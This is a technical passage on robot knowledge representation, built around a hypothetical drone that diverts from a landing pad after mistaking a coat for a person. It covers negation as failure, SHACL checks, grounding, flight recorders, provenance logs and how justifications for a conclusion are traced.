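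Datalog with arithmetic and negation looks like the least risky choice for rules as simple as the drone's. None of the five rules depends on itself, so evaluation always finishes, and every conclusion has a finite derivation that can be stored. The concepts can stay in OWL, as long as someone checks after each change that the rules still use the same concepts.

### When nothing is recorded about pad B

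Suppose no camera has covered pad B, so the records at 412 s don't include its status. Suppose also that a programmer has changed the end of R4 from "recorded as clear" to "not blocked", which sounds like the same thing.

Under the open-world assumption, "not blocked" holds only if it follows from the knowledge base. Pad B is reachable, but the facts are consistent with the pad being either empty or occupied by a person, so neither "blocked" nor "not blocked" follows. R4 doesn't fire, and pad A remains the destination even though the drone has concluded that it is blocked. The missing fact prevents an unsafe diversion but doesn't make the flight safe, so the designers need another rule for this case, such as one that makes the drone hover and alert the operator while the charge lasts.

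Negation as failure gives the opposite result. The reasoner tries to prove that pad B is blocked. R2 requires the pad to be occupied, which under R1 requires a person within 30 m, and the store lists no such person. The proof fails, so "not blocked" succeeds and the drone diverts to pad B. If people are there, it flies towards them. Its trace contains the line "pad B is not blocked" whether a camera has just found the pad empty or nothing has checked it.

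In ASP, a rule for usable pads might read `usable(P) :- pad(P), not blocked(P).`, where `:-` means "if". *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) defines a candidate set of statements as a stable model if it is the unique smallest model of the program's reduct. To form the reduct, the solver deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate set contradicts, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.

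If the only fact is that B is a pad, the candidate "B is a pad, B is usable" is a stable model. It doesn't contain "blocked", so the usability rule reduces to "B is usable if it is a pad". If the store also records a person within 30 m of B, the rules make B occupied and therefore blocked. The reduct then no longer contains the usability rule, and "usable" is absent from the stable model. Adding a fact has removed a conclusion, which can't happen in OWL.

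PLANTA's planner follows this convention by accepting a design unless the knowledge base marks it as unusable. For the underwater vehicle, a rule marks a search pattern as unusable if the measured visibility is lower than the pattern needs. If the knowledge base held no measured visibility, that rule could not fire, and every pattern would stay available, including the high-altitude one that needs the clearest water.

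Old facts cause a related problem. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) gives a rule that ASP programs commonly use to reason over a sequence of steps: if something holds at one step and there is no evidence of a change, it holds at the next. If a camera recorded pad B as clear at 60 s and never viewed it again, the program still derives that the pad is clear at 412 s by applying the rule 352 times, once per second. Giving each observation an expiry time prevents this but leaves the status of more pads unknown.

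Negation as failure is harmless where the list of facts is complete. The company knows its own pads, so it can safely conclude from its database that no other pad is nearer, but it doesn't know where people are. For incomplete facts like these, ASP has a second, explicit negation, which an author can use to require positive evidence that the pad is not blocked. Testers can find dangerous uses of negation as failure in any language by deleting each observation in turn and rerunning the rules. If a deletion permits an action that the drone would not otherwise have taken, somebody should examine the rule that permitted it.

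### Recording why a rule exists

A trace at 412 s would show that o17 was 18 m from pad A and that R1 has a limit of 30 m. An operator might then ask why the limit is 30 m, but the trace would not include the reason.

William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In a 1983 paper, he discussed a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition. From the rule alone, a student couldn't tell when a doctor might reasonably break it, for example to treat a life-threatening infection. Clancey also found reasons hidden in the order of conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule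 didn't distinguish this age check from the medical evidence.

William Swartout reached a similar conclusion, also in 1983, from a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. It could describe its steps in English but couldn't justify them, because the programmers had used medical reasons to write the code but hadn't included them in it. His system, XPLAIN, stored medical facts and general principles of treatment separately. An automatic programmer derived the advice program from them and recorded each step. When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, it could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so high calcium calls for a smaller dose.

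Few robot builders will generate their rules from principles, but they can record the reason for each rule. An invented record for R1 might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A person within 30 m of a pad makes the pad occupied |
| Purpose | Keep rotors away from people who may not expect a landing |
| Source | Company landing procedure, version 4; distance from braking tests |
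| Owner | Head of flight safety |
| Undecided | Whether trained pad attendants count |

The last entry would have helped the engineer who classed attendants as people. The owner matters too, because a rule nobody owns tends to stay in place long after the reason for it has gone.

*PolicyKG* (2026), a recent example of this practice, uses language models to turn written university regulations into machine-checkable constraints. Each constraint records its severity and whether it is an obligation, and keeps the original sentence, such as "Students must register before classes begin", as a comment that auditors can compare with the formal version. But the comment has no effect on the check, so an engineer can change one and forget the other. MYCIN avoided this mismatch by generating its English text from the rules, while XPLAIN generated the program itself from the reasons behind it.

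Some rules are based only on a pattern in data. Zaki trained a decision tree on 214 glass samples and turned its branches into SWRL rules with a script and some human help. One branch classifies a sample as tableware if it has little barium, magnesium and potassium and more than 13.75% sodium oxide. Nine training samples fit that branch, and the whole tree was right about 67% of the time in cross-validation. The "purpose" entry for such a rule should give the dataset, the number of examples and the error rate.

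A reviewer can easily write just "safety" in the purpose field. To test an entry, someone who didn't write the rule can use the stated purpose to decide an unusual case, such as a person behind a fence 25 m from the pad, and compare their answer with the rule owner's.

### Checking a robot's map with SHACL

The closed-world view is useful for finding gaps in the records. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) is W3C's language for checking RDF data. A shape selects the things to check, usually every member of a concept, and lists the conditions they must meet. A shape for the drone could require every pad to have exactly one status and an observation time. *Bridging Bots* uses shapes to check a household robot's observations, for example to reject an environment with no components.

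OWL handles missing data differently. Given the axiom that every pad has a status, an OWL reasoner infers that pad B has one that nobody has recorded, and reports no error. *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (2025) explains that SHACL treats the data as complete, so it reports the missing status as a violation. W3C's SHACL specification also allows for checking data together with an OWL ontology, but according to the same paper gives no guidance on how to do it. The result can depend on whether the reasoner or the SHACL check runs first. If a shape requires every blocked pad to have a recorded cause, and the check runs before the reasoner applies R1 and R2, the store contains no blocked pads, so the check passes without examining anything.

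In *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman apply SHACL to a map that a program builds from camera images. A neural network labels regions of each image, and the program turns them into triples such as "robot, inside, restricted zone". Rules add further relations, such as "near" for two things less than 0.5 m apart. Fourteen SHACL shapes then cover forbidden positions, motion limits such as 0.5 m/s in a caution zone, and the relations that the rules add. The route planner penalizes paths close to restricted zones.

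With the checks, the planner's smallest clearance on recorded data rose from 4.2 to 4.8 pixels, but the rate of rule violations stayed at 11.8%. The paper also claims that more than 95% of its data conformed to the rules. Both figures can be correct only if they measure different things.

Passing a SHACL check is limited evidence. *RDFdL* (2026) points out that SHACL can confirm that a reading of 185 degrees with the heater off fits the description of a hot, switched-off state, but can't prove that the system can reach that state safely. SHACL also would not have detected that the coat was wrongly recorded as a person, because the fact about o17 was well formed, with a score, a time and a distance.

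### How long the reasoning takes

*SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)* (2025) shows that a validator can evaluate each constraint once and finish in polynomial time if no shape refers to itself, even indirectly. Planning with an ontology takes longer than validation, according to recent measurements.

| Test | Knowledge base | Where it ran | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Gasperis and colleagues, map check | 31 classes, 14 shapes | Google Colab, Nvidia T4 processor | Up to about 10 ms per query, on average |
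| PLANTA, underwater inspection | 44 objects, 115 facts, 54 derived predicates | Gazebo simulator | 0.88 to 1.86 s to adapt |
| PLANTA, largest map | 947 objects, 8,878 facts, 53 derived predicates | Generated planning problems | 0.95 s to plan |
| PLANTA, all difficulties combined | 173 objects, 1,635 facts, 53 derived predicates | Generated planning problems | 13.73 s to plan |

None of these times comes from a physical robot. They also measure different things. The underwater figure runs from when a requirement fails until the vehicle finishes changing its configuration, whereas the map-check figure covers only a query. In the map-check project, labelling an image took up to 200 ms and planning a route took about a second, so the reasoner was a small part of the delay.

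The number of facts is a poor guide to planning time. PLANTA's largest map had more than five times as many facts as the combined test, but planning on it took about a fourteenth of the time. Rezende Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra kinds of action in the combined test, which multiply the choices at every step. Those times are for a search that accepts any workable plan. A search for the shortest plan took 189 s on average.

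A manager based on a behaviour tree adapted the same underwater vehicle in about 0.1 s. In the test that combined thruster failures with changing visibility, it also inspected more pipeline, averaging 49.8 m compared with 43.6 m for PLANTA. Its faster reactions may partly explain this, though the experiments don't establish the cause. A drone at 10 m/s covers about 19 m in 1.86 s and 137 m in 13.73 s. An ontology-based planner can therefore choose a landing pad, but avoiding a bird requires a faster system.

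An older comparison suggests that part of the query time comes from the choice of software. Crespo and colleagues put the same small model of two rooms and their contents into KnowRob and an SQL database. Both gave the same answers, but KnowRob took 16 to 63 ms per query and the database took 2 to 4 ms. However, programmers had to write the database queries in advance, so an unforeseen question would need new code.

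### Faults in the knowledge base

A missing concept produces no error message, so without checks it may go unnoticed until there is an accident. If the detector labels a deer on pad B and the ontology has no concept for animals, the program that creates facts may drop the label, and R1 checks only for people. Designers can detect this by logging every label that matches no concept and reviewing the list regularly. They can also use competency questions. For example, a question about battery reserve would reveal the gap in Onto4drone right away.

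Two sensible rules can conflict. Say the designers add R5, which sends the drone back to base if it loses its radio link. If the link fails just as pad A becomes blocked, R4 can select pad B while R5 selects the base. The symptom depends on the language:

- In OWL, if a drone can have only one destination, the reasoner concludes that pad B and the base are the same place. It reports a contradiction only if someone has declared them different.
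- A Prolog program that asks for one destination takes the first it finds, so the order of rules in the file decides where the drone goes.
- An ASP program with a constraint against two destinations has no stable model, and returns nothing.

Before flight, engineers can use an ASP solver to search for any combination of facts that makes both rules fire. They then have to decide which rule takes priority and record the decision and who owns it. Otherwise, the reason for the decision will be as hard to find as the reason for MYCIN's question about alcoholism.

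Inconsistent axioms do more damage. If a detector gives o17 0.62 for "person" and 0.55 for "post", R0 produces two facts, that o17 is a person and that o17 is a post. If an axiom states that nothing is both, the whole knowledge base cannot be true. Every statement then follows from it, because there is no case where the knowledge base is true and the statement is false. That includes both "pad B is clear" and "pad B is blocked".

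When an ontology is inconsistent, most OWL reasoners report the inconsistency and return no other answers, which would leave a drone in flight without conclusions. Standard tools can check for inconsistency and for concepts that could never have a member. Zaki ran such a check on the model of a wheeled robot before applying its rules. The check finds contradictions among the axioms but not those that a detector introduces later, so the drone should test new facts on a copy of the knowledge base before adding them. If a new fact causes a contradiction, algorithms that compute justifications can find the smallest set of statements that contradict each other.

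A rule base can also become too large for anyone to review. Five rules form 10 pairs that might interact, and 200 rules form 19,900. Automatic translation adds more to review. It produced 54 derived predicates in PLANTA's underwater test, and an engineer who reads only the original ontology hasn't read what the planner executes. Warning signs include rules that no test has ever triggered and rules whose owner has left the company. A team can check more directly by planting errors in a copy, such as a limit of 3 m in place of 30 m, and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers miss a third of the planted errors, they have probably missed a good share of the real ones.

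## Linking sensors to concepts and recording what the machine believed

Even if reviewers removed every error in R1 to R4, the drone would still fly away from a coat on a fence post, because the mistake happens earlier, in grounding, the step that turns sensor data into facts stated in the ontology's concepts. Grounding is a chain of programs, each of which passes on less information than it receives. The drone therefore has to separately save, during the flight, any intermediate data an investigator may need.

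### From pixels to a stored fact

In RoboEarth, a European project of the early 2010s that let robots share knowledge, engineers wrote most of the facts by hand. Bozcuoğlu and Liu (2025) recall in *RecipeMasterLLM* that the robots' perception and control routines then added changes, such as an object's new position. The fact "o17 is a person" is this kind of addition. The following example, which includes some invented details, shows how it might enter the drone's knowledge base.

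| Step | Result for o17 | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | An image in which the coat covers 40 by 90 pixels | Anything outside the image or between two images |
| Detector | A box around the coat, scored 0.62 for "person" and 0.35 for "post" | The pixels, and any box with very low scores |
| Tracker | One name, o17, for boxes in successive images that seem to show the same thing | How doubtful each match was |
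| Position estimate | 18 m from pad A | The margin of error, say 4 m either way |
| Choice of label | "Person", 0.62 | The runner-up, "post" |
| R0 | The fact "o17 is a person" | The score of 0.62 |

Some of these losses are harmless. With an error of ±4 m, an object measured at 18 m is certainly within R1's limit of 30 m. An object measured at 29 m might not be, but R1 treats both distances as exact. Tracking errors can do more damage. If somebody walks past the post, the tracker may move the name o17 from the coat to the walker, and the stored facts will then describe one object that was a coat and later a person. The usual sign is a sudden jump in o17's position or size.

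The robot's estimate of its own position is reduced to a single fact in the same way. Beetz, Beßler and colleagues explain in *KnowRob 2.0* that a robot typically estimates its position with a Bayesian filter, which assigns a probability to every possible position. The knowledge base can then state the most probable one as the robot's position. If the filter gives 51% to one corridor and 49% to an identical one next to it, the stated fact places the robot in the first corridor and omits the second.

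KnowRob computes many of its facts only when a program queries them. A programmer can, for example, define an object as reachable if the motion planner finds a collision-free path to it. Copying the stored facts every second would miss this result, and repeating the calculation after the robot has moved might give a different one. The recorder therefore has to save each computed result when a rule uses it.

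Comparing the stored facts with a photograph can catch grounding errors. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023) describes software for household robots that keeps a simulated 3D copy of the surroundings. A program can draw a picture from this copy and compare it with the real camera image from the same moment. For the drone, the drawn picture would show a person near pad A where the photograph showed a coat. The software also makes what its developers call a weak closed-world assumption, which means it reasons as if the copy included every object present but continues to check for new ones. The same comparison can reveal an object missing from the copy.

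### Thresholds and chained errors

R0 uses a hard threshold of 0.5, which keeps the trace short because o17 is either classified as a person or not. But when the score wavers between 0.48 and 0.52, the fact that o17 is a person comes and goes several times a second, and the drone's destination may change with it. Designers often prevent this with two thresholds, for example adding the fact at 0.5 and withdrawing it only below 0.35. Whether a score of 0.4 counts as a person then depends on earlier scores, so the record must include those too.

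The right threshold for diverting depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person, and suppose that landing near a person is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary diversion. The expected loss is then 50*p* for landing and 1 − *p* for diverting, so diverting is better once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a delivery company is unlikely to believe they are.

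This calculation also assumes that the detector is calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.62 corresponds to a 62% chance. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident, with scores higher than their accuracy justified. A company can check its own detector by collecting past detections with scores near 0.6 and counting how many were people.

Even when individual scores are good, the chance of an error grows with the number of facts a decision depends on. The diversion assumes that o17 is a person, that o17 is within 30 m of pad A, that the battery holds 31%, that the flight to pad B will use 9 percentage points of charge, and that pad B is clear. If each premise is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). To get all five right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about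 99% of the time.

The premises probably aren't independent. An error in the drone's position could affect both the distance to pad A and the cost of reaching pad B. The chance that all five premises are right could be anywhere from 75%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if all five always occur together. An action based on a false premise can also still be right. If a real person had been standing near pad A outside the camera's view, the diversion would have been correct, though for a reason missing from the record.

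A system can avoid a hard threshold by attaching probabilities to facts. In ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog, the programmer supplies these probabilities, and the program calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which it holds. Suppose a second object near pad A, o18, has a 30% chance of being a person, independently of o17. Pad A is unoccupied only if neither object is a person, which has a probability of 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.266. The probability that it is occupied is therefore about 73%.

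That figure is more informative than R0's plain "yes", but its trace is harder to read. When the facts were treated as certain, o17 alone was enough to make the pad occupied, whereas the probability depends on all three ways the pad could be occupied (o17 alone, o18 alone, or both). Ten uncertain objects give 1,024 combinations. R4 would also still need a threshold to turn 73% into a decision, because the drone must either divert or not.

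For rules as simple as the drone's, it seems better to reason with hard facts and store the scores beside them. The operator gets a short trace, and an engineer can calculate the probabilities afterwards.

### What the record should contain

Researchers often call the contents of a robot's knowledge base its beliefs. Olivares Alarcos notes that when a robot updates its beliefs after an unexpected change, the people around it may not be able to tell. A record lets people review those updates later. An invented entry for o17 could look like this.

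| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | o17 is a person |
| Time of the image | 411.7 s |
| Added to the knowledge base | 411.9 s |
| Withdrawn | 500 s, after a report from the ground crew |
| Source | Forward camera, image 4117; detector version 2.3 |
| Scores | Person 0.62, post 0.35 |
| Added by | R0, rule file version 12 |
| Vocabulary | Ontology version 7 |

The ground crew's correction gets an entry of its own instead of overwriting this one.

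Other entries record the rules that fired, the commands and the operator's inputs. Each command needs two timestamps, one from the planner that sent it and one from the flight controller that received it, because a lost command would go unnoticed without the second. Entries for operator inputs should also record what was on the screen, since an operator who did nothing may have had no warning to react to.

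The record should also identify the version of the rules in use, which is easy to neglect because the rules seem to belong to the engineers' files. Suppose that after the diversion the company raises R0's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. An investigator who reruns the flight's facts under the new rules will find that o17 is not classified as a person and pad A is not blocked, and may start looking for a software fault that doesn't exist. A version number helps if nobody edits the file without changing the number. A cryptographic hash is safer, because it is a short code computed from the file's contents and changes with any edit. The company must also keep the old files, since nobody can recover the rules from a hash.

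### Full snapshots and change logs

Full snapshots copy every current fact at a fixed interval. Taking ten snapshots a second of 200 facts during a 30-minute flight produces 200 × 10 × 1,800 = 3.6 million entries. A change log stores one starting snapshot and then only the changes. At two changes a second, the same flight adds 3,600 entries, a thousandth as many.

A program reconstructs the knowledge base at 412 s by starting from the first snapshot and applying every change up to that time. One missing entry can make the reconstruction wrong until the same fact changes again. Designers can limit such errors by taking a new snapshot every minute. Thirty snapshots of 200 facts add 6,000 entries, bringing the total to only 9,600.

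A log that records only changes has two problems. A battery reading changes slightly almost every time, so someone has to decide how large a change to record, such as a whole percentage point. And if a camera views pad B ten times and it is clear each time, the log contains only the first observation, so an investigator can't tell whether the camera viewed the pad again. The log should therefore include repeated observations of anything that can go out of date.

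Images take up far more space than facts. At an assumed 100 bytes per entry, the 3,600 changes need 360 kB. Saving one image every 10 s, at about 300 kB each, needs roughly 55 MB. A drone flying at 10 m/s also covers 100 m between saved images, so none of them may show the coat. Saving each image that R0 uses to add a fact would take less space and be much more useful.

### Describing origins with PROV

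PROV is W3C's general model for recording where a piece of data came from, published in 2013. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing such as an image, a label or a fact. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. For o17, the main links might be:

```
detection4117  used               image4117
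label17        wasGeneratedBy     detection4117
detection4117  wasAssociatedWith  detector2.3
fact17         wasDerivedFrom     label17
fact17         wasInvalidatedBy   correction500
```

An engineer can follow these links from `fact17` back to the image and look at the coat. PROV has an OWL version, so the engineer can store the links as RDF triples and search them with SPARQL. Five links for each of 3,600 changes come to 18,000 triples, which is a small file.

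PROV has no standard place for a confidence score, and its closest equivalent to a rule is a "plan", the steps an agent intended to follow. Designers have to add confidence scores and any other details of the rules themselves. A PROV link is also only a claim, so if code writes `wasDerivedFrom` with the wrong label, an engineer who follows the link will reach the wrong image without seeing an error message.

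### Episodic memories and openEASE

*Learning to Forget* (2026) lists several ways a robot can store a history of its own activity: log files, ontologies, databases, numerical vectors inside a neural network, and text written by a language model. It describes the vectors as more flexible but hard to interpret. Text is easy to read, but a model that summarises a flight could turn "labelled as a person at 0.62" into "a person", so an auditor would still need the original entries.

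KnowRob's developers combine a detailed recording of positions, images and control signals with a symbolic description of the tasks the robot performed and their goals and effects. They call the result a narrative-enabled episodic memory. In an example from Beetz and colleagues, a robot clearing a table detects an object, and the memory links the detection to the object's description, the captured image and the region of the image that contains the object. If a drone kept the same links for o17, an engineer could go straight to the part of the image that shows the coat. The published example has no confidence score, so the drone's designers would have to add one.

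The *NEEM Handbook*, by Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, gives more practical detail on making these memories. Each memory includes the complete ontology, so later users don't have to find the right version. Facts that programs stated directly go in a different folder from facts that the reasoner inferred. Positions of moving parts are updated about ten times a second, while fixed parts may need an entry only every two seconds. The handbook's sections on joint positions and contact forces are unfinished and contain only Latin filler text.

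If the ontology has no concept for an object, the logger files it as a DesignedArtifact, something people made for a purpose, and adds the original label as a comment. The logger would therefore record a deer on pad B as a manufactured object. That is wrong, but better than dropping the label, because a search of the comments for "Unknown Object" would find the deer.

Because the memories share an ontology, researchers can compare recordings made with different tools or in different conditions, as *EASELAN* (2025) points out. They can do this through openEASE, a web service for storing, querying and replaying the memories. In *Reasoning on Communication Between Agents in a Human-Robot Rescue Team*, Bozcuoğlu, Yazdani and colleagues used openEASE for a quadcopter working with a human rescuer. They stored the plan's events in OWL and the sensor data in a database, and wrote Prolog queries to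 retrieve the human's command and the drone's flight path.

In one simulated run, the human told the drone to "Navigate the area behind me" and it flew to the area in front. In the other, it carried out "Explore 200 mt far away" correctly. Two runs can't support the researchers' conclusion that commands with absolute positions work better than relative ones, and their own example of an absolute position, an area 500 m ahead, depends on which way somebody is facing. The experiment is better evidence that a record can reveal a misunderstanding. However, the published queries return only the command and the resulting flight, not the drone's interpretation of "behind me", which is where the error must have happened.

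*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning for Robots that Safely Interact with Human Co-Workers* (Bartels, Beßler and Beetz, 2019) extended KnowRob's memories so that robots could answer questions about their actions in terms of safety concepts. In CRAM, the last moment of the memory being recorded is also the robot's current beliefs, which it can use to diagnose and recover from failures. As with MYCIN's rules, there is no second copy that might differ, but the robot therefore depends on its recorder.

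### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to deploy robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that for robots with built-in ethical rules, the box should also record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning. The paper left open which data to keep, how often to record them and for how long.

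*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard that answers some of these questions for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's operation. The draft has fields for sensor readings, camera images, battery level, commands to each actuator and the position it reached, typed or spoken user commands, and the robot's decisions. The entry for a decision has a numerical code and, optionally, a reason in words. In the sample record, code 0020 has the reason "obstacle detected".

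An entry like that for the drone might read "pad A blocked", which would not help anyone find the coat. The draft has no dedicated field for a confidence score or a rule version, although manufacturers can define extra fields. It also makes every sensor, actuator and decision field optional, presumably because robots differ, so a box could include every required field and still hold little beyond times and checksums.

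Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that the robot would then have to read from the box, which would no longer be a passive, one-way recorder. The drone could avoid this by answering the operator from its working memory and sending a copy of every entry to a recorder that it can't read.

Several teams have built such recorders. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports tests of several models, including boxes for two small research robots, the e-puck and MIRO. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a separate design meant to work on many kinds of robot. Engineers list the robot's data sources in a configuration file, and the box won't record any source they forget to list. Filters convert messages from different formats into a common one with time stamps.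 Moving the box to a new robot should require only a new file and perhaps new filters.

On 15 July 2022, RoboTIPS, the project behind the draft standard, staged an accident with a Pepper care robot that carried an ethical black box. Five volunteers acted out the scene and two investigators examined it. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise in which volunteer investigators combined the box's data with interviews. The Pepper robot followed a predefined behaviour, so its staged accident was a better test of how people use a log than of whether a log captures an unexpected decision.

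### How a record goes wrong

Each computer on a drone may have its own clock. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 50 parts per million, which is 0.09 s in a 30-minute flight but more than 4 s a day. If nobody synchronises the clocks for a week, the flight controller may appear to receive the diversion command half a minute before the planner sent it. An effect recorded before its cause is the clearest sign of a clock error. Winfield and colleagues' draft requires each record to include both the robot's time and the box's, so an investigator can calculate the difference.

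The draft's sample log contains a time error, probably a copying mistake. A user's "Run" command has the time 08:40:27.100, the same as an earlier "Halt" command, although the records before and after it are from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. Sorting the log by time would make it look as if the user cancelled the halt at once, when the real gap was 11 to 13 seconds. The error is visible because the sample numbers its entries in order.

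The draft suggests recording actuators and short-range sensors every 2 s. If a fact is overwritten after half a second, a recorder that checks the knowledge base at that rate has a one in four chance of catching it. A rule that fired without the facts it needed is a sign that the recorder missed something. Software can avoid this gap by sending each change to the recorder before any rule uses it. But if the drone has to wait for confirmation that each entry is stored, a full memory card could delay a landing. It's safer for a drone in flight to send each entry without waiting, and to number the entries so that any losses show.

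Recorders also overwrite their memory. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. At one record every 2 s, the 400 records in the draft's sample would cover just over 13 minutes. If the drone landed at pad B and stayed switched on, it could overwrite its records of the diversion before anyone arrived. The recorder should lock the relevant records after a diversion, and the company should copy them soon after landing.

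A crash can destroy the last entries before they reach permanent storage, and a weak radio link can drop entries on the way to the ground. Missing entries are obvious in a series of regular snapshots. In a change log, however, ten seconds without entries might mean that nothing changed or that the recorder had stopped. Writing a short "still running" entry every second removes this ambiguity and adds 1,800 entries to the log of a 30-minute flight.

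The draft protects each record with a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function. This can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because someone who changes 0.62 to 0.92 can calculate a new checksum. The draft also specifies a 64-bit hash but provides only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.

A stronger method is to include a cryptographic hash of the previous entry in each new one. Changing the score breaks the link to the next entry, unless the forger recalculates every later hash as well. To detect that, the drone can send its latest hash to an independent server every minute, so that a rewritten log no longer matches the hashes on the server. Cutting off the end of a log leaves the remaining links intact, so the recorder should also write a closing entry after each flight. If the closing entry is missing, investigators have to work out whether somebody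 deleted it or the drone lost power before writing it.

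## Tracing a conclusion back to its facts and rules

A complete, untampered log lists thousands of facts, rules and commands in chronological order, most of which had nothing to do with the diversion. To learn why the drone left pad A, an investigator must find the entries that the decision depended on. A program can find them by following the rules from the facts to the decision, or from the decision back to the facts.

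### Deriving the diversion in both directions

Forward chaining starts with the stored facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. It adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until a round produces nothing new. With the records at 412 s, the run looks like this.

| Round | Rule | What the rule uses | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R0 | Camera label "person", 0.62 | o17 is a person |
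| 1 | R3 | Battery 31%, cost 9 points, reserve 10 points | Pad B is reachable |
| 2 | R1 | o17 is a person, 18 m from pad A | Pad A is occupied |
| 3 | R2 | Pad A is occupied | Pad A is blocked |
| 4 | R4 | Pad A is planned and blocked; pad B is reachable and recorded as clear | Divert to pad B |
| 5 | None | | None |

In round 1, the reasoner also tries R3 on the base, but 24 + 10 = 34 is more than 31, so the rule doesn't fire. On a real flight, much of a forward run would be irrelevant to the decision. For example, a drone with forty pads on its map would also work out which of the other pads it could reach.

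Backward chaining, the method MYCIN used, starts from the conclusion and looks for rules that could establish it. R4 is the only rule that can order a diversion, so its conditions become the next goals. The search continues until it reaches stored facts. The result is a proof tree, shown here with the source of each line on the right.

```
divert to pad B                             R4
├─ the planned destination is pad A         stored
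├─ pad A is blocked                         R2
│  └─ pad A is occupied                     R1
│     ├─ o17 is a person                    R0
│     │  └─ camera label "person", 0.62     stored
│     └─ o17 is 18 m from pad A             stored
├─ pad B is reachable                       R3
│  ├─ the battery is at 31%                 stored
│  ├─ flying to pad B uses 9 points         stored
│  └─ the landing reserve is 10 points      stored
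├─ pad B is recorded as clear               stored
└─ no nearer destination qualifies          ?
```

A forward reasoner can produce the same tree if it stores, with each new conclusion, the rule and the facts that produced it.

*Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx, 2026) defines a proof tree exactly. Every leaf must be a stored fact or a rule without conditions. Each remaining node must match the conclusion of some rule, and the nodes directly below it must match that rule's conditions, with each variable keeping the same value across the conclusion and conditions. A small checking program can therefore verify a tree without relying on the reasoner that built it. For example, it would reject a tree that applied R1 to one object's label and another object's distance.

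It would also reject the last line of the tree above. That line comes from the word "nearest" in R4, but it is neither a stored fact nor the conclusion of any of the five rules. Many tracing programs leave such lines out.

### Finding one justification, then all of them

A justification contains only the statements a conclusion was derived from, without the steps in between. If O is the knowledge base, α is the conclusion and ⊨ means "entails", a justification is a set J ⊆ O such that J ⊨ α and no proper subset of J entails α. J is "smallest" only in this sense, so another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer statements.

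Suppose that a second person, o18, is on record 25 m from pad A. To keep the example short, "o17 is a person" and "o18 is a person" count here as stored facts instead of conclusions of R0. "Pad A is blocked" then has two justifications:

- J1 = {o17 is a person, o17 is 18 m from landing pad A, R1, R2}
- J2 = {o18 is a person, o18 is 25 m from landing pad A, R1, R2}

A program can find one of them using only a reasoner's yes-or-no answers. It adds statements to an empty set until the conclusion follows. Suppose it adds the battery level, both facts about o17, "o18 is a person", R1 and R2, in that order, and the conclusion follows once R2 is added. The program then removes the statements one at a time, putting back any whose removal stops the conclusion from following. Only the battery level and "o18 is a person" stay out, and the remaining four statements are J1. If it had added both facts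 about o18 first, it would have found J2.

One round of removals is enough because adding statements never cancels a conclusion in OWL or in rules without negation as failure. A statement needed to reach the conclusion from a larger set is therefore still needed after other statements are removed.

To find all the justifications, the program can build a hitting-set tree. Raymond Reiter published the idea in 1987 for diagnosing faulty equipment, and Aditya Kalyanpur and colleagues applied it to OWL in 2007. The program takes a justification, deletes one of its statements from the knowledge base and searches again. If the conclusion still follows, the new search finds a justification that doesn't use the deleted statement. The program repeats this for every statement in every justification it finds, and each branch ends when the conclusion no longer follows.

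| Deleted from the knowledge base | Justification that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | J1 found first |
| R1 | None |
| R2 | None |
| "o17 is a person" | J2 |
| Distance of o17 | J2 |
| "o17 is a person" and "o18 is a person" | None |
| "o17 is a person" and distance of o18 | None |
| Distance of o17 and "o18 is a person" | None |
| Distance of o17 and distance of o18 | None |

The six rows that end in "None" after a deletion are the six minimal ways to remove the conclusion. Each set of deletions removes at least one fact or rule from both J1 and J2. The full tree has 13 nodes, but the program can skip the four that add R1 or R2 to another deletion, since deleting either rule alone is enough. It can also reuse J2 instead of finding it twice, which leaves eight searches. If the camera labels were the starting facts, R0 would belong to both justifications, and deleting it would be a seventh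 way to remove the conclusion.

These are logical options, not recommendations. Deleting R1 would unblock pad A but also let the drone land beside anyone at any pad. The list is more useful for working out whether an error mattered. An engineer who sees only J1 and knows that o17 was a coat will conclude that a better detector would have kept the drone on course. That is wrong in this variant, because o18 would have blocked the pad anyway.

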